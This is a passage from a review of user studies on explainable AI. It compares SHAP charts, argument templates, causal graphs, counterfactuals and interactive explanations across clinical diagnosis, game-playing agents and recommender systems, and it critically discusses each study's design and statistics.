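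| Counterfactual | With A and B, the diagnosis would most likely be Y. With C and D, it would most likely be Z. | With clear triggers and a fluctuating course, it would be a psychogenic seizure. With epileptic patterns on the EEG and attacks that didn't start only while standing or walking, it would be epilepsy. |
| Exclusion | A and B make Y very unlikely. C and D make Z very unlikely. | There are no clear triggers and no epileptic patterns on the EEG, so epilepsy is very unlikely. There is no psychiatric history and no uncoordinated movement, so a psychogenic seizure is very unlikely. |

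The first argument goes from symptoms to diagnosis, in the opposite direction to the network's arrows, as the naive Bayes explanations did. All three are arguments only in the everyday sense of reasons for a conclusion. They have no strengths or extensions, and none attacks another, although the exclusion argument comes close to an attack because it gives evidence against rival diagnoses.

The researchers also edited LIME's output. If one of its top two features was not on the medical experts' list for the diagnosis, they replaced it with a less important feature that was. If the network relied mainly on something that doctors consider irrelevant, the explanation would therefore omit it and cite a sensible symptom instead. This editing makes an argument more plausible to a physician but reduces its descriptive accuracy, and it can hide faults in the network that a physician should know about.

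### What the physicians thought of them

The study used ten real cases: four of epilepsy, three of syncope and three of psychogenic seizures. For each one, the physicians read a short report, chose a diagnosis, said how sure they were and explained their choice in their own words. They then rated each argument from 1 to 5 on whether it was comprehensible, plausible and complete, and on whether they would use a similar one with a colleague. They were experienced in diagnosing seizures but rated their experience with AI at only 1.71 out of 5 on average. (That average works for seven people but not for eight, so one physician probably skipped the question.)

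Physicians rated attribution-based arguments highest for comprehensibility and plausibility. The median comprehensibility rating was above 3 for all three types, but the gap between attribution-based arguments and the other two was larger for plausibility. Physicians rated attribution-based arguments as moderately complete and the others as rather low in completeness. Most would not use any of the three with a colleague, though a few would use all of them. Liedeker and colleagues present these ratings only as box plots and report no statistical tests, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

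The completeness ratings surprised the researchers, who write that all the explanations had the same number of features. But in their templates, the counterfactual and exclusion arguments use two features for each rival diagnosis, up to four in total. Physicians therefore found the longer arguments less complete, perhaps because neither gives positive evidence for the diagnosis. For example, they explain why the patient doesn't have epilepsy or a psychogenic seizure, but not why the patient seems to have syncope.

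The physicians also had little need for help. Their average confidence in their own diagnoses was 4.13 out of 5, and every diagnosis they chose was correct, though some physicians did not answer in two of the ten cases. In Antaki and Leudar's terms, these specialists needed explanations more than arguments, because they had few doubts. A junior doctor might have rated the arguments differently.

### How the physicians explained their own diagnoses

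In their own explanations, the physicians most often said that the case was typical of the diagnosis. The next most common approach was to rule out other diagnoses, followed by listing symptoms. Some physicians combined these approaches. For example, one wrote that the history and the description of the seizure were typical and that nothing pointed to another diagnosis.

The physicians often excluded alternatives themselves but gave the exclusion arguments low ratings, possibly because the generated arguments were weak. A physician who writes that nothing points to another diagnosis has considered the whole case, whereas the template argument against epilepsy relies on two missing features. Liedeker and colleagues say that the presence or absence of an isolated symptom can't reliably settle this diagnosis. The argument may also have looked false. It included the claim that the syncope patient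 had no clear triggers, but one physician listed triggers among the reasons for diagnosing syncope in the same patient.

None of the templates could be used to express that a case was typical. A physician who calls a case typical is comparing it with a familiar picture of the disease, whereas LIME and counterfactual explanations compare a patient with altered versions of the same patient. Showing similar past cases might convey typicality better than any of the three arguments did.

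In interviews after the study, the physicians gave other reasons for not using the arguments with colleagues. Nobody had told them how reliable the explanations were or how certain the predictions were. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for every case, because they expected explanations to vary with a case's complexity. Some suggested giving less experienced doctors more detail. They disagreed about whether to add information such as charts or statistics on similar patients, which some feared would overload them.

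The study shows which of three kinds of sentence the eight specialists preferred. It doesn't show whether they would prefer arguments to attribution scores, because none of them saw LIME's scores. It also doesn't show whether the arguments improve diagnoses, because the physicians made their diagnoses first and didn't revise them after reading the arguments.

### Adding a clinical explanation to SHAP

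*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in npj Digital Medicine, did compare scores with words, and it measured decisions. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience of prescribing blood products before surgery. They made a decision about each case, received advice from a decision-support system, and then decided again. The advice came in three formats, with six cases for each:

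- the result only
- the result with a SHAP explanation
- the result with a SHAP explanation and a clinical explanation

The researchers measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first decision towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final decision} - \text{first decision}}{\text{advice} - \text{first decision}}$$

For example, if a doctor plans to order two units of blood, is advised to order four and settles on three, the weight is 0.5.

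| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Usability out of 100, everyone | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The clinical explanation led to the highest acceptance overall. Trust followed the same order, rising among residents from 25.7 to 28.8 with SHAP and to 31.0 with the clinical explanation added. For faculty, the most senior group, SHAP alone raised the weight of advice by 0.23, and the clinical explanation added another 0.16. For residents, the clinical explanation made a larger difference than SHAP. The differences among fellows were not statistically significant, and neither were those among clinicians in surgical departments, whose weights were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58.

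This is good evidence that a clinical explanation makes doctors more willing to follow advice, but it doesn't show why. The third format added a clinical explanation to everything in the second. That explanation could have helped because it included how a finding affects the need for blood, because it gave reasons for the recommendation, or just because it put an unfamiliar chart into plain language. Separating these possibilities would require at least one more format, such as a plain-language reading of the SHAP values with no clinical reasoning. If that worked equally well, neither causal content nor argumentative form would be necessary.

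The weight of advice also measures only how closely doctors followed the system. Following it more closely improves or worsens a decision depending on whether the advice is good.

### Clinical terms or plain language

*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a person's risk of psychosis from the transcript of a clinical interview. Ordinary SHAP output for text scores single words, which mean little out of context, so the researchers worked with clinicians to develop new formats. One adds up the SHAP values for each area of symptoms, such as ideas of guilt, and shows each total as a bar. Another uses a language model to write a short summary with a quotation from the interview. Twenty-eight clinical experts rated the formats' interpretability from 1 to 5.

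| Format | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| SHAP bars for single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript coloured by SHAP value | 2.50 |
| SHAP bars for areas of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Written summary | 4.08 |
| Bars for areas of symptoms, with a written summary | 4.32 |

Showing bars for symptoms instead of words raised the rating by 1.53 points, and adding a written summary raised it by another 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from grouping the scores into units that clinicians use. The summary also added facts about the person, so plain language may not account for all of the 0.61. Fong and colleagues asked only for opinions and did not test whether any format improved decisions.

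A bar chart of symptom areas is still feature attribution, and symptom areas are not causes. The result suggests that some complaints about SHAP are really about the features it scores. It also fits a study in which the features were already familiar. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist about a system that predicts when heart failure is about to get worse. For one patient, the participants compared a SHAP chart of laboratory values, a table of counterfactual changes, and a written rule giving conditions that lead to the prediction. Twelve of the 15 ranked the chart first, and ten ranked the written rule last.

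Ten participants questioned the clinical relevance of the rule, the only explanation in words, and many also found it incomplete. Putting an explanation in words therefore can't make up for thin content. Participants liked the chart's overview and said it agreed with their own judgement. However, one cardiologist had to ask what a SHAP value was, and the interviewers gave everyone a short introduction to each format. Some participants misread the counterfactual table as a series of steps, when each row was a separate alternative.

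Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to separate content from format with 69 medical students. The students saw fictitious patients and their risk of cancer of the gullet or stomach, as estimated by a tool called QCancer. Each student compared SHAP charts with a simpler kind of attribution score, called Occlusion-1, which appeared either as a chart or as text. Occlusion-1 sets one feature to the value for a healthy person, leaves the rest alone, and reports the change in the predicted risk:

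$$e_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ set to its healthy value})$$

For a 65-year-old heavy smoker with a predicted risk of 31.9%, difficulty swallowing scored 30.8 percentage points, meaning that her predicted risk would have been about 1.1% without that symptom. These scores are easy to put into a sentence, but they don't add up to the predicted risk. The six scores that the students saw total about 108 points because her risk factors amplify each other.

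The students rated their understanding of the text 0.67 points higher than the SHAP chart, on a scale from 0 to 10. The Occlusion-1 chart scored 0.51 points higher than SHAP, which was not statistically significant, but there was also no clear difference between the text and the Occlusion-1 chart when compared directly. For trust, the Occlusion-1 chart scored significantly higher than SHAP, but the text did not. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often the critical factor. Their results for lay people support this better than their results for the students, for whom the simpler Occlusion-1 scores seem to have mattered at least as much as format. The experiment had no text version of SHAP, so it can't show which mattered more.

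The students' own ratings may also overstate how much they understood. Rago and colleagues gave them four descriptions of what a feature's percentage meant and asked them to choose the correct one. The odds of a correct answer correspond to a probability of about 24% for SHAP and about 39% for Occlusion-1, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

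Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, gave five people with healthcare backgrounds the same SHAP scores and counterfactual explanations for a heart disease predictor, once through a chatbot and once through a dashboard. The participants had no clear preference. They found the chatbot easier to start with, while the dashboard let them see more at once, and all three who gave interviews wanted a combination. Five people are far too few to rule out an advantage for the chatbot, but the design is well suited to testing the form of an explanation separately from its content.

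### Preferences and correct decisions

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians each saw ten predictions of whether a COVID-19 patient needed to be in hospital. Each prediction came with a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and an explanation from a Bayesian network. The clinicians preferred SHAP overall and rated the network lowest, though doctors can like an explanation and still follow bad advice. The researchers suggest that the network may have been unclear or not explained well enough in the training session.

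Half of the 100 predictions differed from what had happened to the patient, but the clinicians agreed with 86% of all predictions. They must therefore have accepted at least 36 of the 50 incorrect ones, even if they agreed with every correct one. Some of those were probably borderline cases in which either choice was defensible. The clinicians gave their verdicts after seeing all three explanations, and none judged the predictions without explanations, so these errors can't be attributed to SHAP or to explanations in general.

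In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues measured accuracy directly. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group had no help, and the other three got advice from the language model GPT-4. Of these three, one group got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one got a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, and one got a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

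The list of five diagnoses is the closest of these to the exclusion arguments, since it explains why some alternatives are less likely. It was not significantly better than no help. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists with the list still followed that choice in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth.

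The headline figure may overstate the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, because the accuracy of GPT-4's advice also differed between formats. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave little explanation, and 65% when it gave a list of diagnoses and only the first was counted. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But it had no significant advantage in the cases where the advice and explanations were equally right or wrong in every format. The experiment compared only verbal explanations and had no SHAP group, so it does not show how they compare with feature-attribution scores.

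Radiologists in the three groups with advice rated its helpfulness about equally, although the groups differed in accuracy. This mismatch is a problem for every study here that relies on ratings, including Liedeker and colleagues'.

In an experiment on skin disease with 153 primary care physicians, adding a language model's explanation to an AI's prediction did not make the physicians more accurate. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with both, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

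## Lay people using causal and argumentative explanations

The physicians who judged the arguments about epilepsy and syncope chose the right diagnosis in every case they answered. But lay people often can't tell whether a prediction is right, and they may know nothing about how the predictor works. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, tested whether causal explanations help such people understand a program that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings and train armies to destroy each other. The program is a reinforcement learning agent, which learned to play by trial and error.

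### Why a supply depot and not barracks

The method needs a causal graph of the game, which the researchers supplied. Each arrow in the graph belongs to an action, so the numbers of supply depots and barracks, for example, affect the size of the army only when the agent trains new units. As the agent learns to play, the method uses the agent's experience to estimate an equation for the effects of each action.

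When someone asks why the agent did something, the method follows the arrows from that action to the agent's goals. For example, building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which allows a larger army, which can destroy more enemy units and buildings. A long chain could overwhelm the reader, so the method keeps only the variable that the action changes first, the goals, and the variables just before the goals.

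People can also ask why the agent didn't do something else. Suppose it builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has 12 workers, one depot, two barracks and 22 army units, and it has destroyed ten units and seven buildings. The method estimates the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. In the published example, these are the same except that the agent has three depots. The answer mentions only the difference. It says that building a depot was more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. (The paper's formal definition would change only the barracks and whatever depends on them, so the example doesn't quite follow it.)

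This sentence leaves out the army, the step that connects depots with destruction. It also leaves out the number three. Participants saw the relevant part of the graph next to the text, and the graph could fill in the missing step.

The graph describes how actions affect the game, not how the agent's neural network chooses them. Madumal and colleagues therefore checked whether their model could predict the agent's actions. Its accuracy was as high as 94.7% in StarCraft II, but no more than 56.9% for an agent that controls a walking robot. The explanations are believable for this StarCraft agent, but the same method could mislead people about a different agent.

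### Guessing the agent's next move

The researchers recruited 120 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them evenly into four groups. The first group watched the game without explanations. The second received explanations of which relevant variables an action was likely to increase, with a graph but no causal chain. The third received the causal explanations, and the fourth received a more detailed version that broke actions into smaller steps.

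Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips, and those in the groups with explanations could ask about the agent's choices. Next, they watched eight new clips and had to pick what the agent would do next in each. A correct answer earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong answer earned none. In four of these clips, the agent's behaviour followed a chain from the training, while the other four required participants to combine chains.

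| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | *p*, compared with causal |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | – |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 0.735 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.034 |
| None | 8.53 | 0.006 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8, so the raw scores make the weaker groups look better than they were. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for that answer, the causal group's mean corresponded to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight, compared with 4.5 for the relevant-variables group and 4.2 for the group given no explanation. The gain is useful but uncertain, since the 95% interval for the advantage over relevant variables runs from 0.1 to 3.8 points.

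People given relevant-variable explanations did barely better than those given no explanation (*p* = 0.930). The group given detailed causal explanations didn't do significantly better than either group without causal chains, which suggests that having more to read doesn't by itself explain why the causal group did well. But the causal explanations also told people what the agent was trying to achieve. No group received a plain statement of the agent's goals, which might have helped as much as the causal chain did.

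Participants rated the causal explanations significantly higher than the relevant-variable explanations for being complete, sufficiently detailed and satisfying, by about 0.7 to 1 point on a five-point scale. Trust did not differ significantly on any of four measures. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft player.

### Why predictions are a better test than ratings

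The same experiment shows that self-ratings can miss a real difference in understanding. The causal group predicted the agent's behavior better than the group without explanations, but it rated its own understanding only 0.33 points higher, which was not significant (*p* = 0.497).

Asking people to predict a model's output can also reveal when an explanation only sounds good. Researchers call this kind of test simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which people predict an output from the input and the explanation, from counterfactual simulation, in which they predict what happens after the input changes. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people instead must find a change that would alter the model's prediction. Answers to all these tasks can be marked right or wrong, whereas people can sincerely rate an empty explanation as clear.

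Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared deliberately empty explanations with informative ones. Their 189 participants chose the age at which people should start claiming US Social Security payments. They practised on ten cases, seeing the best age after each answer, and then did ten more without help. During practice, one group got only the correct answers, a second also got empty explanations, and a third also got informative ones. For a person who should wait until 70, the empty explanation was that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The informative one was that the person would live a long time, so waiting would pay off through larger monthly payments.

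| Practice | Mean error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| Informative explanations | 2.52 |
| No explanations | 2.87 |
| Empty explanations | 3.05 |

The informative explanations led to significantly smaller errors than the empty ones (*p* = 0.0025). Their advantage over no explanation was not quite significant for errors (*p* = 0.073), but it was for the bonus that participants earned by choosing accurately (*p* = 0.036). Yet the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the software, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. People who did better in the test were happier with the practice, so some ratings may reflect a person's performance more than the quality of the explanation.

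Forward simulation, which asks people to predict a model's decisions, can't measure whether they understand the route to a decision, the main thing that a causal model adds to SHAP. A person who confused the Old Boys' Club Bank with the one that checks credit first would still predict every decision correctly. To test this understanding, researchers have to ask about a step along the route, such as whether the bank ever looked at Alice's credit score.

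### Causal graphs against SHAP values

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) directly compares a causal graph with SHAP, using an agent that plays MicroRTS, a simpler strategy game. The method estimates the graph from recorded games. Experts chose its variables, which are the numbers of each kind of unit on each side. For a given moment, the graph shows how strongly each number affects the others. Zhang and colleagues say the graph imitates the agent's behaviour but doesn't recover its internal reasoning.

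Eight experienced players predicted what would happen a few steps later. Each answered different questions with the causal graph and with SHAP values. All eight answers were correct with the causal graph, compared with four out of eight with SHAP values.

The debate about SHAP needs comparisons like this one, but this study is far too small to settle anything. If each player answered one question per condition, as the totals suggest, the whole difference comes from four people, and four differences would all point the same way by chance one time in eight. The players had also studied a causal graph of the agent's overall strategy just before the test, which gave them practice with the causal format but not with SHAP. However, only the SHAP condition let them look back at earlier moments in the game. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. Each participant had also played strategy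 games for more than seven years, so they were not lay people.

Even these players did not always find the graph easy to read. At one point it showed two kinds of unit each reducing the number of the other, which one player found hard to understand until the experimenter clarified it. The arrows represented a trade-off, because making more of one kind leaves less for the other. A lay reader would presumably need similar help.

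Lay people's reactions to counterfactual explanations are mixed. In a loan task, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that participants rated them less understandable than feature-based explanations. But when the AI's prediction was correct, counterfactuals increased participants' reliance on it and reduced their mental effort. The paper also warns that people may overestimate how well they understand feature scores. If so, participants may have rated counterfactuals lower partly because they judged their understanding of these harder explanations more accurately.

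In these experiments, an explanation labelled "causal" can also contain very little causal information. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests whether AI models can stand in for human participants. Its human benchmark ranks counterfactual explanations first, causal ones second and a control condition last. Its causal explanation is a single sentence stating that one feature's value was part of the reason for the label. That is closer to one bar of a SHAP chart put into words than to the causal chains in the StarCraft experiment. A poor result for such a sentence wouldn't be evidence against explanations that trace a chain of causes.

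### Causes that people can act on

A causal model usually offers several true explanations, and somebody has to choose between them. For example, either having less stomach acid or eating a banana would have prevented a person's heartburn. Stomach acid is the direct cause, but eating a banana is something the person can choose to do.

Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2022), in *One counterfactual does not make an explanation*, asked people which kind of cause they find more useful in a counterfactual explanation. They calculated counterfactuals from three causal Bayesian networks, about heartburn, car accidents and loans. Each of 13 questions paired a direct cause with a cause further back that the researchers thought people could change more easily. Participants did not see the networks. At the end, they ranked the causes by how easily they could change each one, and the analysis used their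 own rankings.

The 49 usable questionnaires contained 637 choices, and in 402 of them people preferred the cause they considered easier to change. The preference was strongest for heartburn, at 70%. It was 64% for accidents and 57% for loans, where it was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06). The significance tests seem to treat each person's answers as independent, so their *p*-values are probably too small. Counting people rather than choices avoids that problem, and *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks* (Butz, Hommersom and colleagues, 2024) reports that 76% of participants chose the more changeable cause more often than not.

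The 2024 paper found no overall preference for short causal chains, although many methods for explaining Bayesian networks assume one. People preferred longer chains for accidents and shorter ones for loans. This is a problem for argument graphs that put the most direct reasons next to the outcome. A cause three steps back may be more useful to an applicant. A causal graph can show that cause but not whether it is changeable, and it isn't obvious who should add that information. The researchers' view of which cause was more changeable matched the participants' in only 396 of the 637 cases.

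People's preferences may also be a poor guide to which explanations to give them. In the heartburn questions, only 44% of participants' choices were for the change more likely to work, compared with 87% in the loan questions. A system that gives people the kind of explanation they like could steer them towards easy changes that do little. Butz and colleagues also measured perceived usefulness, not whether anyone could use the advice. Every option was a causal counterfactual, so their results help to choose between causal explanations but don't show that people need them.

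### Arguing with a film recommender

In *Argumentation as a Framework for Interactive Explanations for Recommendations*, Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues (2020) let people question and correct a system that recommends films. The system estimates how much a user likes each actor, director and genre, and combines these estimates to predict a rating for a new film.

In their example, ratings run from −1 to 1. A user has given *My Fair Lady* a 1, *The Birds* 0.4 and *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg* −0.8. Averaging the films that share each feature gives Audrey Hepburn 1, drama 0.2 and romance −0.8. *Breakfast at Tiffany's* has all three features. Its two genres average −0.3, and with a weight of 0.8 for genre and 0.5 for actors, its predicted rating is

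$$\frac{0.8 \times (-0.3) + 0.5 \times 1}{0.8 + 0.5} = 0.2$$

The system turns this calculation into a bipolar argumentation framework. Hepburn and drama support the film, romance attacks it, and *My Fair Lady* supports Hepburn. The arrows follow the predictor's own steps, so the explanation is descriptively accurate, but here they mostly show which terms in a weighted average are positive or negative. No reason defeats another, unlike in the bank example, where the rule about women defeated Alice's credit as a reason.

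A user who disagrees with a recommendation can ask why the system predicts she likes a film's actors, and then why it predicts she likes Hepburn. She can reply that she doesn't care about actors, that she dislikes Hepburn or *My Fair Lady*, or that she doesn't care what similar users think. Each reply changes a rating or a weight. If she gives Hepburn −0.5, the prediction for *Breakfast at Tiffany's* falls to about −0.38, and predictions for other unrated films with Hepburn fall too. Rago and colleagues proved that corrections change the predictions in the intended direction, but they did not test whether users ended up with better recommendations.

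They did test three formats on 51 people recruited online who disagreed with at least one of the system's predictions about their taste:

- a table of up to three features, with their types and star ratings
- a text that followed one path, from the film to a feature and then to another film
- a conversation that revealed the same path step by step

Before and after their first explanation, participants chose from nine descriptions of how the system worked. Significantly more of them chose the correct one afterwards (*p* < 0.001), with little difference between the formats. Their trust in the recommendations also rose (*p* = 0.017), but their feeling of understanding did not change significantly. In contrast, the empty explanations about Social Security satisfied people without teaching them anything.

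The *p*-value makes the gain in understanding look more impressive than it is. The text nearly gives the correct answer by stating that the system inferred a liking for Hepburn from another film. Everyone who answered the question twice saw an explanation in between, so some people may also have improved just by thinking about it again.

The conversation contained the same information as the text, so this was a fairly clean test of interactivity. Conversation brought no measurable benefit, and people slightly preferred the text because they liked having everything at once. But they did use the conversation, with two or more replies in 18 of 19 cases. However, for hotel recommendations, *Effects of Interactivity and Presentation on Review-Based Explanations for Recommendations* used explanations inspired by dialogue and formal arguments, and found that more interactive versions improved people's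 ratings of explanation quality, effectiveness and trust. These were all perceptions, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

### Separating information from form

Adding text to a SHAP chart can help lay people even if the text contains no causal knowledge or arguments. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay people rated SHAP charts as easier to understand with general explanatory text, and easier still with text adapted to the context. Experts, who could already read the charts, gained little from the adaptation.

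More information doesn't always make an explanation better. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 people in which larger explanations made participants slower and less satisfied. In another, with 70 people, the amount of information made no significant difference to performance. By contrast, *Argumentative explanations for interactive recommendations* (Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues, 2021) found that people choosing films generally preferred more information, though their tastes varied. Choosing a film is a low-stakes task that people enjoy, which may explain this preference.

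*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that having an explanation mattered but its format did not. Participants tried to cook a perfect simulated egg with help from Bayesian optimisation, a method that suggests which settings to try next. The planned group size was 62, and a simple comparison between groups of that size could easily miss a small effect.

People may also want different formats at different times. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) describes a system that writes a direct explanation and a story from the same causal facts. When 24 participants could browse freely, they used a graph to understand the overall structure and read the texts when a particular point was unclear.

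The effect of argumentative form is harder to isolate. *Argumentation based explanations* (Naveed, Donkers and Ziegler, 2018) compared baseline explanations with ones that gave points both for and against a recommended item. Different people preferred different levels of argument, according to Rago and colleagues' summary. But including points against an item adds information as well as changing the form of the explanation. The table groups the main comparisons by what they test and lists what else could explain the results.

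| Study | Comparison | Mainly tests | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | Causal chain or relevant variables | Causal content | The chain included the agent's goals |
| Zhang and colleagues | Causal graph or SHAP values | Causal content | Practice with graphs, access to earlier moments |
| Butz and colleagues | Changeable cause or direct cause | Choice of causal content | How likely the change was to work |
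| Shymanski and colleagues | Informative or empty sentences | Amount of information | Informative sentences gave causal reasons |
| *ContextualSHAP* | SHAP with or without text | Amount of information | Plain language |
| Rago and colleagues | Conversation or text | Interactivity | Little, since both gave the same path |
| *Argumentation based explanations* | Points for and against, or a baseline | Argumentative form | More information |

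People in Albini and colleagues' earlier experiment read plus and minus arrows as intended, but the experiment had no comparison group, so it doesn't isolate the effect of argumentative form either. The film recommender's table and text are the closest these studies come to comparing scores with arguments. The table listed features with star ratings, much like a short attribution chart, while the text gave a chain of reasons. Both came from the same argument graph, but the table showed more features and the text traced one of them further back. Participants learned how the system worked about equally well from either, and slightly more preferred the table.
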